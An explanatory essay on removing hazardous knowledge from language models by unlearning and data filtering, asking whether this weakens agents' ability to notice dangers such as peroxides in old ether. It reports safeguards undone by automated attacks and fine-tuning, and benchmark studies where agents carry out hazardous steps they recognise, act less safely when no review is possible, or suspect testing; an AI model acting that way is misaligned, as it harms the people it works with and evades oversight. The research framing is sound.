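# Removing hazardous knowledge from AI models without losing the ability to notice danger

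## Why remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and what might be lost

Hazardous knowledge is information that would materially help someone cause serious harm. Developers who remove it from a large language model aim to make the model useless to someone who wants to build a chemical or biological weapon or attack a computer network. They can leave the relevant material out of the training data or alter the model after training. Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it also has legitimate uses. For example, a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker may need the same virology. Some of it may also be protective knowledge, the information needed to notice, explain or avoid a danger. If so, removing it could make a model less useful to attackers but also worse at noticing that its own next step could cause an accident.

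### How a model comes to hold hazardous knowledge

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the model billions or trillions of examples and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. The model picks up broad knowledge, including from any virology papers and hacking tutorials in the data. A shorter stage, post-training, then shapes how the model behaves, for example by rewarding the answers developers want.

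An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal using tools, which may include a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. The user usually states the goal in ordinary language. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, discusses agents that can search the literature, design laboratory protocols, run code and order reagents. Bengio and colleagues regard an agent's failures as riskier than a chatbot's because a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, while an agent may already have acted.

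In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, and often add filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Both methods leave the knowledge in the weights, and users can sometimes reach it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, chose two questions that the model Yi-34B refused and used an automated attack to search for prompts it would answer. The attack extracted answers to both questions in fewer than 50 steps.

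Refusals offer even less protection in an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Users run it on their own machines, so the developer cannot apply a filter or recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards. An attacker may not need dangerous data to do this. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, writes in a companion post, also called *Deep Ignorance*, that some safeguards broke down after fine-tuning on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. EleutherAI concludes that a model is of little help to a bomber if it does not know how to make a bomb, even if it never refuses.

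### Unlearning, data filtering and the two usual tests

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that performance on unrelated tasks should stay the same. Developers therefore use a forget set, which holds examples of the knowledge they want to remove, and a retain set, which holds examples of what they want to keep. A widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text. Losing harmless or protective knowledge along with the target is called collateral loss.

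Data filtering acts earlier, removing unwanted material from the training data so that the model never learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents, and in one version of their filter a small classifier then decided which of those to drop. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the leading developers increasingly filter their pretraining data, and that the critical difficulty is getting good labels at that scale. Unwanted passages also often appear in otherwise harmless documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes, so a filter that discards whole documents can remove too much.

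Researchers mostly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to test whether a removal has worked. Li and colleagues built it at a cost of more than $200,000, and it consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. (The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157, the size of the first release.) Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and a successful removal lowers a model's score towards that figure.

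WMDP measures hazardous knowledge by proxy, because a public list of real weapons secrets would help attackers. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues take a low score as evidence that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would want, but they don't take a high score as proof that it is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. *Autonomous Research Agents* is more sceptical of low scores on such a test, calling them a weak check on what an agent can do once it has tools.

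Researchers usually use MMLU to check whether removal has damaged a model's other knowledge. Like WMDP, it is a multiple-choice test, and it covers academic subjects from chemistry to law. Guessing at random would score 25%, and leading models now score above 90%. If a model's WMDP score falls sharply while its MMLU score stays about the same, researchers generally count the removal a success. Neither test puts a model in a situation where something is about to go wrong and checks whether it notices.

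That gap matters because hazardous knowledge bears on two kinds of harm. Misuse is harm that someone intentionally uses the model to cause, while an accident is unintended harm from an action the agent takes or recommends. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar line between malicious use and malfunctions. Lacking hazardous knowledge makes a model safer against misuse because it can't pass that knowledge on to the user, but it may also prevent the model from giving a warning that the user would want before an accident.

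### An old bottle of ether

Suppose an agent runs a laboratory bench, and a researcher tells it to evaporate an old bottle of the common solvent diethyl ether to dryness. The researcher means no harm, and the instruction doesn't mention any danger.

Ether reacts slowly with oxygen from the air to form peroxides, and can do so even in a bottle that looks tightly closed. The University of Edinburgh warns its laboratories that these unstable compounds can detonate violently once evaporation has concentrated them and heat, shock or friction disturbs them. According to the University of North Carolina's *Laboratory Safety Manual*, dissolved peroxides do not normally explode below about 1%. But as ether evaporates, the peroxides largely stay behind. If a bottle contains 100 milligrams of peroxide per litre, roughly 0.01%, boiling off nine-tenths of the liquid raises the concentration to about 0.1%.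 Boiling off 99% raises it to 1%, and further evaporation leaves only the dangerous residue. UNC instructs its laboratories to test the solvent before evaporating it and to leave at least a tenth of the liquid in the flask.

UC Irvine's *Peroxide Explosion Injures Campus Researcher* describes a very similar accident in a laboratory at Berkeley. An undergraduate was removing solvents from a solid on a rotary evaporator when she adjusted the flask and it exploded. Her goggles protected her eyes, but she needed stitches above them. The procedure had used ether and tetrahydrofuran, which both form peroxides, and the tetrahydrofuran bottle later tested above 100 milligrams per litre of peroxides. The laboratory knew that tetrahydrofuran could form peroxides but had trusted the inert gas in the bottle to prevent them, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the accident.

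To stop, the agent would have to know that ether forms peroxides, that an old bottle has had time to accumulate them, that evaporation concentrates them, and that the dry residue can explode at a touch. It would then have to connect these facts to the bottle in front of it, even though nobody has mentioned peroxides. This step is hazard recognition, which means noticing, without being told, that a planned action or a situation could cause harm. The agent would then have to act on what it noticed, for example by running a test or asking the researcher. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) separates these stages into knowledge, identification and execution. An agent can fail at any of them, but removing hazardous knowledge directly affects the first.

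Removing chemical weapons knowledge from a model might also remove knowledge that chemists use to stay safe. In describing how an attacker might proceed, Li and colleagues list knowledge of the stability of explosives, because the attacker wants the material to go off only at the chosen time and place. A chemist with an old bottle of ether also needs to know about stability, to avoid an explosion.

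But warnings about peroxides are ordinary laboratory safety, and a careful forget set might not include anything close to them. WMDP mostly leaves out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, because removing it could harm legitimate users. It also doesn't try unlearning on chemistry, because it was unclear whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. At the other extreme, a developer could try to remove everything a model could use to work out how to make a weapon. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) considers removing all high-school chemistry for this purpose, which would presumably remove the ether warning too, and judges it likely overbroad.

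### The dilemma as an argument

Barez and colleagues come close to stating the general worry. Removing dual-use knowledge, they write, can leave blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms. Their example is a model that has lost its detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities and so might fail to identify and avoid similar ones in a new setting. They present this as a practical dilemma, with an example and no measurement. Spelled out for agents and accidents, the argument needs five premises:

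1. Removing hazardous knowledge from a model reduces misuse.
2. Agents must notice the hazards in their own actions.
3. Noticing those hazards draws on the knowledge that developers remove.
4. Removal cannot spare the part that noticing needs.
5. Nothing outside the model makes up for the loss.

Conclusion: removal buys less misuse with more accidents.

Premise 1 establishes the benefit of removing hazardous knowledge, and the other four together establish the loss. Someone who rejects premise 1 should therefore favor removal less, since the loss would remain without the benefit. Rejecting any of the other premises makes removal look better. All five can be disputed.

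A critic of premise 1 can point out that a model may rebuild the removed knowledge. Barez and colleagues raise this possibility for chemical synthesis and cyberattacks, where harmless facts that remain in the model might combine into a harmful ability. Premise 2 depends on what people let agents do. An agent that only formats spreadsheets has few hazards to notice, and a laboratory could keep its agents away from solvents.

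Premise 3 requires the two kinds of knowledge to overlap, and they may overlap less than they seem to. One can know that old ether is dangerous without knowing how to make an explosive. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) make a related claim, that a model refuses hazardous questions more precisely the more it still knows about the hazardous subject. Their experiments test how far a model refuses hazardous questions while still answering harmless ones close to them. Spotting a danger in one's own plan is a different task, so their findings support premise 3 only by inference. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, suggests that agents may miss dangers for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Most of the agents in it refused a harmful task when the user stated the harm, yet many carried out the same task when they had to infer the harm from what was on the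 screen. If agents often overlook dangers they already know about, losing some of that knowledge might change less than the argument assumes.

The case for premise 4 rests on how a model stores what it has learned. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), hazardous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so an unconstrained change to the weights aimed at one degrades the other. One objection is that a method that constrains the change might do better. Experiments are needed to determine whether any method does well enough, and the answer could differ between chemistry, biology and cybersecurity.

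A defender of removal can answer premise 5 by pointing out that an agent does not have to carry everything in its weights. The laboratory could put its safety manual into the agent's instructions, or have a chemist approve each procedure. EleutherAI found that models that had never learned a filtered subject could still answer questions about it fairly well when given the relevant text. But an attacker can supply a text too, which weakens the defender's position on premise 1. An agent that does not suspect the bottle is dangerous also has no particular reason to look up peroxides, so it could miss the danger unless someone has arranged for the warning to reach it.

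Evidence on any one premise settles only part of the argument. To test the conclusion about accidents directly, researchers could give the same model the ether task and many others like it, before and after removing the hazardous knowledge, and count how often it stops. They would also have to include safe tasks to check that the model stops because it recognises a hazard, since it might stop at everything.

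## Knowing how to cause harm and knowing that harm is near

Premise 3 holds that an agent notices hazards by drawing on the knowledge developers remove. It is hard to assess while the word "knowledge" covers so much. A model may know five different things about a danger, and the bottle of ether gives an example of each:

- The warning: old ether can explode.
- The conditions: the danger grows with age, contact with air and evaporation, and peaks when the flask is nearly dry.
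- The mechanism: oxygen turns some of the ether into peroxides, which are unstable and stay behind when the ether boils off.
- The method: how to cause an explosion on purpose, of a chosen size and at a chosen time.
- The prevention: keep little ether in stock, date the bottles, test before distilling and never distil to dryness.

An attacker mainly needs the method. The warning is nearly useless to someone who wants an explosion, since it gives no reliable way of producing one. The mechanism and the conditions become useful when a recipe fails and the attacker has to work out why, and an attacker who wants to survive the work also needs some knowledge of prevention. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that the ability to make a toxic molecule depends on what the user already knows as well as on the model. A trained chemist might need only a single step from the model,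 while a novice would need nearly everything.

A careful agent needs to know the warning and the conditions to notice the danger, and the prevention to do something about it. It rarely needs the method, because it can take a precaution such as leaving some liquid in a flask without knowing how to build a bomb. Whether it needs the mechanism is disputed. If it doesn't, developers could remove a good deal of science with little loss of safety, but if it does, premise 3 holds for any removal that includes the mechanism.

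### Familiar warnings and new combinations

For the bottle of ether, a memorised rule is enough. UT Austin's *Peroxide Forming Chemicals* gives much the same rule as UNC for any peroxide-forming chemical, which is to test first and leave some liquid behind. An agent that had memorised this rule and knew that diethyl ether was on the list would stop and ask for a test, even if it had no idea what a peroxide is. The rule also applies at the right moment, since most peroxide explosions happen while someone is concentrating or purifying a chemical. But it doesn't cover every case. At the University of York, a bottle of ether exploded spontaneously, which the chemistry department later attributed to peroxides that had built up over years of storage.

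A rule tied to names is easy to bypass by accident. Laboratories also use hydrogen chloride dissolved in ether, and someone reading that label may think only about the acid. After the Berkeley explosion, according to Florida Tech's *Lesson Learned Peroxide Explosion Injures Campus Researcher*, the campus safety office planned to mark this reagent as a potential peroxide former in its chemical inventory. An agent relying on the old inventory would have found no such mark, but it would only have needed to notice the ether, which takes careful reading and no further knowledge of chemistry.

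Isopropanol, the alcohol in many disinfectants, is a harder case. People usually learn to treat it as a fire risk. In a letter to the magazine *C&EN*, reproduced on the safety website ILPI (2016), a group of chemists describe an explosion at the end of a small isopropanol distillation. Until then they had not known that alcohols of this type form peroxides. A handbook entry reproduced by ILPI (2025) lists several more explosions, some involving isopropanol that had stood for five years in a partly empty can.

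According to the handbook, the problem arises because oxygen fairly easily attacks one hydrogen atom in isopropanol, the one on the carbon that carries the alcohol group. Ether has similarly exposed hydrogens on the carbons next to its oxygen atom. Someone who understood this about ether could look at a drawing of isopropanol and suspect the same problem, but knowing only that old ether is dangerous would give them no reason to.

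But the chemists who wrote the letter presumably knew plenty of general chemistry, and they still had the explosion. Someone who knows the mechanism can make the inference but may not do so. Lists can also be updated to include hazards they once missed. The University of Minnesota (2024) includes isopropyl alcohol (isopropanol) among the common chemicals that can form peroxides. A language model can memorise far more lists than a chemist can, so fewer cases may be new to it.

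A list can't include a compound first made after the list was written. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to evaporate a liquid that the laboratory made last year and has kept in a half-full clear bottle by the window. No supplier has sold it, so it has no warning label or safety data sheet. Its structure includes an oxygen atom between two carbons, as ether's does. The agent would have to work out that the liquid could have reacted with air and that a year was long enough for peroxides to form. It would also have to know that the peroxides might stay in the flask, because they are often less volatile than the solvent, as *Replacement of Less-Preferred Dipolar Aprotic and Ethereal Solvents in Synthetic Organic Chemistry* explains. Research agents would probably meet such cases more often than most agents, since their work is often to make new compounds.

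People can follow safety rules and still have accidents. UC Irvine's *Explosion in a Chemistry Research Lab Using Distillation for Final Purification* describes a case in which a test strip had shown less than 0.5 parts per million of peroxide in ether. A graduate student used the ether in a reaction, and the flask exploded when the student later distilled the product under vacuum. An agent that took the test result to mean the ether was safe would have done the same.

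A warning can also go unused. In 2012, a fire at a South Korean plant killed eight workers while the solvent 1,4-dioxane was flowing from a recovery tank into a drum. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* compares dioxane with isopropanol. Both have the same flash point, which is the lowest temperature at which a liquid's vapour can catch fire, so someone who considered only flash point would have treated them as equally dangerous. The paper links the violence of the fire to dioxane's peroxides. The safety data sheet mentioned them, but the company could not find enough further information about the hazard.

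These accidents all happened to people, so they only make it plausible that a model that knows the mechanism would catch more unfamiliar hazards than one that has only a list. To test this, researchers would have to remove a model's knowledge of the mechanism, leave the list in place and see which hazards the model missed.

### The blind-spot argument

The most direct argument for premise 3 is the blind-spot claim, which Barez and colleagues illustrate with a model's detailed understanding of software vulnerabilities. Security professionals need these details, but attackers could misuse them. Barez and colleagues conclude that keeping a model's safety guardrails robust may require preserving some of the knowledge developers want to remove.

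Removing detailed knowledge leaves a model with a blind spot only if the model needs those details to recognise danger. Unfamiliar software flaws are hard to spot without understanding how such flaws work, but a general warning about ether is enough in ordinary cases. The argument is therefore stronger for cybersecurity than for hazards in general.

Barez and colleagues also distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. On this account, noticing a hazard in a new situation is a capability, so it could fail because a single fact was missing. But if a model can rebuild a lost capability from harmless facts, as in the objection to premise 1, it can presumably rebuild hazard recognition too.

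A warning may be much easier to rebuild than instructions for a weapon. An attacker needs every essential step to be right, while a warning only has to establish that something might go wrong. An agent with a vague idea that some solvents become explosive with age could ask for a test strip, and if it was mistaken, the laboratory would lose a few minutes. This seems the best reason to think that removal could hurt attackers more than careful agents. The advantage is limited, because an agent that acted on every vague suspicion would raise constant false alarms, and people would soon stop listening to it.

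Removal might also lead to accidents more directly. According to Barez and colleagues, a model that no longer knows one chemical synthesis could make harmful substances from other materials by a different route. If it also no longer knew that the product was harmful, this could happen without anyone intending it. Like the blind-spot claim, this argument is not based on an experiment.

Some evidence, though, suggests that protective knowledge can survive when related harmful knowledge is removed. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024), researchers wrote 100 harmless questions related to harmful knowledge they had removed. After unlearning, Llama-3.1 still gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them, and Mistral-v0.3 to 99%. However, each question made the subject clear, whereas an agent with an old bottle in front of it would have to work out the subject itself. The paper also leaves a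 systematic study of lost harmless knowledge to future work.

### Chemistry

Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. They made this judgement in advance, so it was not based on observed damage. They still considered the chemistry questions in WMDP a useful way to measure hazard.

The content of the questions may explain why they hesitated. In the first release, 130 of the 412 chemistry questions cover general knowledge, the basic science of dangerous materials and their properties. A miscellaneous group of 42 includes questions on the measures people are likely to take after a chemical attack, which is protective knowledge. Li and colleagues also note that an attacker would need to know properties such as a compound's vapour pressure, solubility and density. Laboratory staff rely on the same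 properties when something spills. Vapour pressure helps them judge whether fumes will fill the room, and density helps them judge whether the vapour will collect near the floor. A model that had lost this knowledge could hardly give sensible advice about ventilation.

Some chemical warnings include the method for causing the harm. Labels on household bleach warn against mixing it with ammonia because the mixture gives off toxic gas, so anyone who reads the label learns how to produce the gas. A developer can't remove that knowledge from a model and keep the warning. Most such cases are minor compared with chemical weapons, and the information is already on the bottle, so a developer has little reason to try.

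Other parts of the chemistry test have almost nothing to do with accidents. The test includes 41 questions on obtaining materials, particularly outside established laboratories, and 15 on avoiding detection. An agent working in a laboratory could lose all of this knowledge and be just as careful. It could also do without most recipes for chemical weapons. But if it plans its own reactions, it needs to know which kinds of compounds are dangerous and roughly how they form, so that it can tell when a side reaction might produce something very toxic.

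*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) tests removal on chemical knowledge, which Li and colleagues left out, as well as on biological and cyber knowledge. It uses only multiple-choice questions, so the results can't show whether a model that has lost its chemical knowledge would still object to evaporating an old solvent.

### Biology

The two kinds of knowledge seem easier to separate in biology. Li and colleagues think that some biological knowledge is mainly useful for attack, and that developers could remove it without much harm to defenders. Their example is the history of bioweapons programmes, which in their view contributes little to countermeasures or to biology in general. They therefore suggest that the biology part of WMDP may be the most useful for reducing risk through unlearning. This is also an expert judgement, and they didn't test whether a model kept its biosafety knowledge after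 unlearning.

Much of biosafety doesn't require knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous. For example, laboratory staff learn to work in a safety cabinet, sterilise their waste and never eat at the bench. Some rules don't even depend on knowing which organism is present. Hospital laboratories teach staff to treat every blood sample as if it were infectious, and an agent that had lost much of its knowledge of virology could still follow that rule. A safety rule about ether is more demanding, because it only helps someone who has recognised the solvent.

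The separation weakens when an agent proposes to change an organism, because containment rules usually start from an organism's known properties and a modification can alter them. Suppose an agent is redesigning a virus that carries genes into patients' cells. To notice that a planned change might make the virus more dangerous, it would need some idea of which kinds of change do so. That is close to the knowledge about altering pathogens that a developer would most want to remove. The laboratory could instead have the agent send every proposed change to human biosafety reviewers. The agent could follow this rule without understanding the risks, but the reviewers would then have to notice the hazards themselves and examine many harmless changes.

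WMDP includes some of this contested material. Of the 1,520 biology questions in the first release, 345 concern research on viral vectors, the modified viruses that deliver genes into cells, and another 240 come under the heading of dual-use virology. Together they make up more than a third of the total. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical value of viral vectors, but argue that giving the general public wide access to this information would bring little benefit and could do harm. They may well be right about the general public, but a gene-therapy laboratory might want its agent to know this material.

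### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, understanding how a harm happens is nearly the same as knowing how to cause it. Introductory programming courses teach students not to paste a user's text straight into a database command, because the database may treat part of the text as an instruction. A student who understands why this is dangerous already understands roughly how someone would exploit it. The same flaw can cause accidents without an attacker. In a badly written program, the name O'Neill may break the command, because the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the name. An agent that writes software has to catch such flaws in its own work.

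Li and colleagues accept that most cybersecurity knowledge serves both attack and defence. In their example, better detection of unusual activity would alert the operators of critical infrastructure to an attack, but it could also help attackers disguise their activity as normal use. About two-thirds of the cyber questions in the first release (1,455 of 2,225) fall under discovering vulnerabilities and turning them into weapons. Many of these test whether a model can understand program code or network traffic, which defenders also need to do. Unlearning cannot take context into account, as *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) notes, so Li and colleagues would give approved defenders access to the original model.

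They also tried to target knowledge of how to carry out attacks. To build the cyber forget set, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "firewall bypass" and "fuzzing tutorial". A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and they kept only those that scored 9 or higher. Passages that discussed attacks without enough detail to carry one out should have received lower scores. But some of the search terms also describe routine work. Many developers use fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it breaks, before they release software. The unlearned models also lost some introductory knowledge of computer security, so the removal went beyond attack methods.

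Other researchers argue that defenders need offensive skill. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that human security teams have long broken into their own systems to find weaknesses. The paper says that current defensive tools look for vulnerabilities but struggle to predict how attacks will happen. An agent that could attack a copy of a system would show which flaws attackers are most likely to use.

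One task is to construct an input that triggers a flaw somewhere in a large program. The agent has to follow how data moves through the program, identify places where a flaw might lie, and then satisfy all the conditions on the path to one of them. A defender must locate the flaw to repair it, and can then run the triggering input again to check whether the repair worked.

The argument is mostly about attacks by other people, so it supports premise 3 only in part. An agent can notice that its own code is unsafe without being able to break into anything. Zhuo and colleagues also assume that attack and defence can be separated to some degree. They would confine attacking agents to isolated replicas of real systems and turn what those agents find into suggested patches and tests. Only defensive agents, which detect, diagnose and repair flaws, would be deployed. If such agents work well, a defender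 can do without much of an attacker's skill, but still has to understand where flaws lie and what causes them.

Lohn (2025) warns in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that it is easy to overstate the similarity between cyber offense and defense. Both sides look for vulnerabilities and break into systems. But only defenders require a second proof of identity at login, restrict access to files, patch flaws, or rewrite programs in memory-safe languages, which stop a program from reading or overwriting memory it shouldn't use. Only attackers plant flaws in a computer's code or wipe the part of the disk it needs to start up.

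Some of these defences make recognition less necessary. A memory-safe language rules out a whole class of errors, so programmers don't have to find each one. But it doesn't stop a program from pasting a user's text into a database command, so an agent still has to recognise that flaw or follow a rule that forbids the practice. Lohn expects the overlap to depend on what defenders spend their time on. It would grow if finding vulnerabilities and staging test break-ins became more central to their work, and shrink if the contest came down to defensive agents strengthening code while offensive agents tried to weaken it.

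Offensive skill can cause accidents. Lohn mentions "grey hat" hackers, who may do accidental damage while probing people's systems without their knowledge. An agent could do similar damage if it knew how to scan a network but not that a scan can crash old industrial equipment. In that case, removing its knowledge of how to scan would make an accident less likely.

### How much the fields overlap

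Comparing subject matter may understate how much two kinds of knowledge overlap inside a model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's knowledge as spread across its parameters and entangled. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* likewise describes hazardous and harmless capabilities as close together in a model's internal activations. Removing knowledge of how to cause a harm could therefore damage the model's ability to warn of it, even if the method and the warning share no facts. The ranking that follows is about what people in each field need to know, and it rests on examples and expert judgement because none of this work measured hazard recognition.

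Cybersecurity appears to have the most overlap, because recognising an unfamiliar flaw takes much the same understanding as exploiting it. An ordinary programming agent could most easily do without knowing how to hide on a computer and keep control of it after a break-in. WMDP's post-exploitation questions test this kind of knowledge, but they make up only 182 of its 2,225 cyber questions.

The overlap is also large in chemistry, because accidents and weapons depend on many of the same facts about reactions and materials. But memorised warnings cover a good share of everyday laboratory hazards, so removing only knowledge of weapons recipes, procurement and evasion might do little harm to a model's ability to notice danger. The risk of missing a hazard is higher when AI agents handle new compounds, or when the removal extends to basic facts about reactivity.

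In routine laboratory work, biology probably has the least overlap between knowing how to cause harm and knowing that harm is near, because general precautions protect people even from organisms they haven't identified. For AI agents that redesign viruses or other organisms, the overlap could be as large as in chemistry or larger, because the changes these agents must learn to avoid are the ones an attacker would want to make.

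## How well models notice hazards when nothing has been removed

An agent that evaporates the old bottle of ether to dryness could have gone wrong in three ways. It may lack the knowledge that ether forms peroxides. It may have that knowledge but fail to recall it, perhaps because it overlooked the date on the bottle. Or it may recall the peroxide risk and still proceed because the researcher told it to. Removing knowledge directly causes only the first failure, so the harm it does depends on how often ordinary models notice hazards now and why they miss the others.

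### Models that lack the fact

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024; a version was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026) tested 19 models on laboratory safety. The simplest part of the test has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with a picture. On the text-only questions, GPT-4o did best, with 86.55% correct, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 84.49%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

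A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant fact. In one question, models had to choose the pair of chemicals most likely to be more toxic together than their separate effects would suggest. GPT-4o wrote that alcohol and chlorinated solvents might do more damage to the liver in combination, which was the right answer, but then chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride on the grounds that both harm the liver. Zhou and colleagues list insufficient knowledge among the causes of such errors, but the most common cause across all models was incorrect safety priorities.

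If models missed hazards mainly because they lacked knowledge, giving them information should help. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write a short note of precautions on each question's topic, such as fume hoods, without seeing the question. The notes raised the accuracy of Vicuna-13B, a small and older model, by about 23%. They made little difference to the proprietary models and sometimes lowered their scores. Zhou and colleagues infer that the proprietary models already knew the material. This inference is weak for GPT-4o, which wrote the notes and so was unlikely to learn anything new from them.

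Retrieving passages from official safety manuals for each question also lowered the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, even though the passages could have contained information the models lacked. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the extra text distracted the models. The system retrieved only two passages per question, so it may have missed the relevant ones.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* tests more directly whether models are ignorant of risks, though in everyday computer tasks rather than laboratories. The researchers collected 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting a user's files without checking whether they mattered. They summarised each case in general terms and asked nine models whether the action was risky. Every model said yes more than 98% of the time. A model that always said yes would have scored 100%,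 because all the cases were risky, but probably few of these models didn't know that deleting unchecked files is risky.

### Facts that do not come to mind

The other part of LabSafety Bench consists of 3,128 open-ended tasks about 404 laboratory scenarios. In just over half of the tasks, the model has to identify hazards, for example by listing possible misuses of the equipment. In the rest, it has to predict the consequences of a particular unsafe action. For each task, human experts working with an AI model drew up the points that a good answer should include. Another model, o3-mini, then checked which of these points an answer covered, and the score is the share covered. A score of 70% means that the model left out 30% of the points, though it may still have named the most serious one.

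DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at predicting consequences, with 85.85%. The highest score for identifying hazards was only 67.85%, from GPT-4o-mini, which led partly because it wrote longer lists. When every model had to name the same number of hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini scored higher. The gap between the two tasks suggests that models are better at explaining a danger someone has pointed out than at noticing one themselves, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

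In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers. GPT-4o warned about fire in three ways but left out burns from the hot containers and the effects of breathing the vapour. It surely had the information that hot glass burns people but failed to recall it. On average, models covered 70% of the points about common hazards but only 53% of those about improper operation. They also did worse in chemistry than in biology or physics, which might reflect gaps in their knowledge as well as poor recall.

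All these tasks ask the model to look for hazards, so a high score would not show that it looks for them unprompted. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation but comes closer to real laboratory work. It uses 164 tasks recorded by a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Models first answered multiple-choice questions about the images. In a freer test, they had to identify what was unsafe, explain the danger and write a plan. In the most dangerous cases, the correct response was to refuse the task.

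Sun and colleagues report that models' scores drop by an average of 32.0% from the multiple-choice test to the freer one. Their results table shows that this is a drop in percentage points, from about 71 to about 39, which is a relative drop of roughly 45%. Stricter marking may explain some of the drop, because the score for the freer test averages ten measures, several of which penalise a model for naming hazards that the experts didn't list. But under the same marking, people with relevant training fell only from 92.0 to 87.3, while the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 53.7.

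GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had the same multiple-choice accuracy, 73.2%, but scored 41.7 and 51.2 on the more open-ended test. This suggests that multiple-choice accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model will notice hazards. Some failures were visual, as models paid little attention to transparent glassware and often missed small details, such as hazard symbols, at low resolution. Scores also fell substantially when Sun and colleagues removed the safety rules from the instructions. The models may have known the rules but needed reminding, or the rules may have given them new information.

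*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* separates failures of recall from ignorance more cleanly, because it uses the same cases throughout. Models recognised almost all of the dangers when they read summaries of the cases. When they read the full records, they called the cases risky only 78% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 60% to 88%. Ignorance can therefore explain very little of the drop.

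### Carrying on anyway

The same researchers then placed each model just before the risky step and let it choose what to do. On average, the models acted safely in only 13% of cases. This figure understates how safely agents act in ordinary use, because the researchers selected cases in which agents had already gone wrong and counted an action as safe only if it received the highest safety mark. It also doesn't show whether a model ignored the danger or never thought of it.

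It does show that most of the failures had a cause other than ignorance. When a second copy of the same model reviewed each proposed action and could reject it, the share of safe actions rose from 9% to 72% for GPT-4o, and from 16% to 78% for DeepSeek-R1. The copy had the same weights, so it knew no more about the risks than the agent did.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) examined the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. It gave 20 models 1,249 partial records of ordinary computer work and asked for the next thought and the next action. When a request could not be carried out without causing harm, the leading proprietary models acted unsafely in 27–40% of cases, and general open-weight models in 58–83%. Models that recognised a risk tended to act more safely, but some went ahead anyway.

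In some versions of a task, Shang and colleagues removed the chance for someone to review an action before it took effect. About 52% of the cases that models had handled safely in the original version then became unsafe. The models had failed to take into account that nobody would catch a mistake, although the danger was no harder to understand.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) contains the test most like the ether example. The models tested include some released in late 2026. Each of the eleven tasks pairs a harmless instruction with a hazard that the instruction doesn't mention. In one, a robot has to prepare a buffer solution by pouring one bottle into another. The laboratory's records show that the bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which give off chlorine when mixed. The robot does one or two harmless jobs first, because in early trials models that met the hazard immediately often suspected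 they were being tested.

Alt gave the same tasks to six models in several forms. In the simplest form, the model said in a chat what a robot should do. In the most realistic, it controlled a simulated robot arm one command at a time and saw the result of each command. Models recommended the dangerous action in 14% of the chats and took it in 47% of the simulator runs. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%.

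Alt also checked what the models had written before each unsafe action. When a model gave a single answer or a complete plan, it had flagged the hazard in 90% of the unsafe cases and shown no sign of noticing it in 3%. When it worked step by step, the figures were 55% and 32%. In the remaining cases, it mentioned the dangerous object or substance without treating it as a hazard. Before pouring the bleach into the acid, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that this would produce chlorine gas and planned to mention the gas in its report afterwards. It then told the operator, "The run sheet asks for exactly this, so I carried it out."

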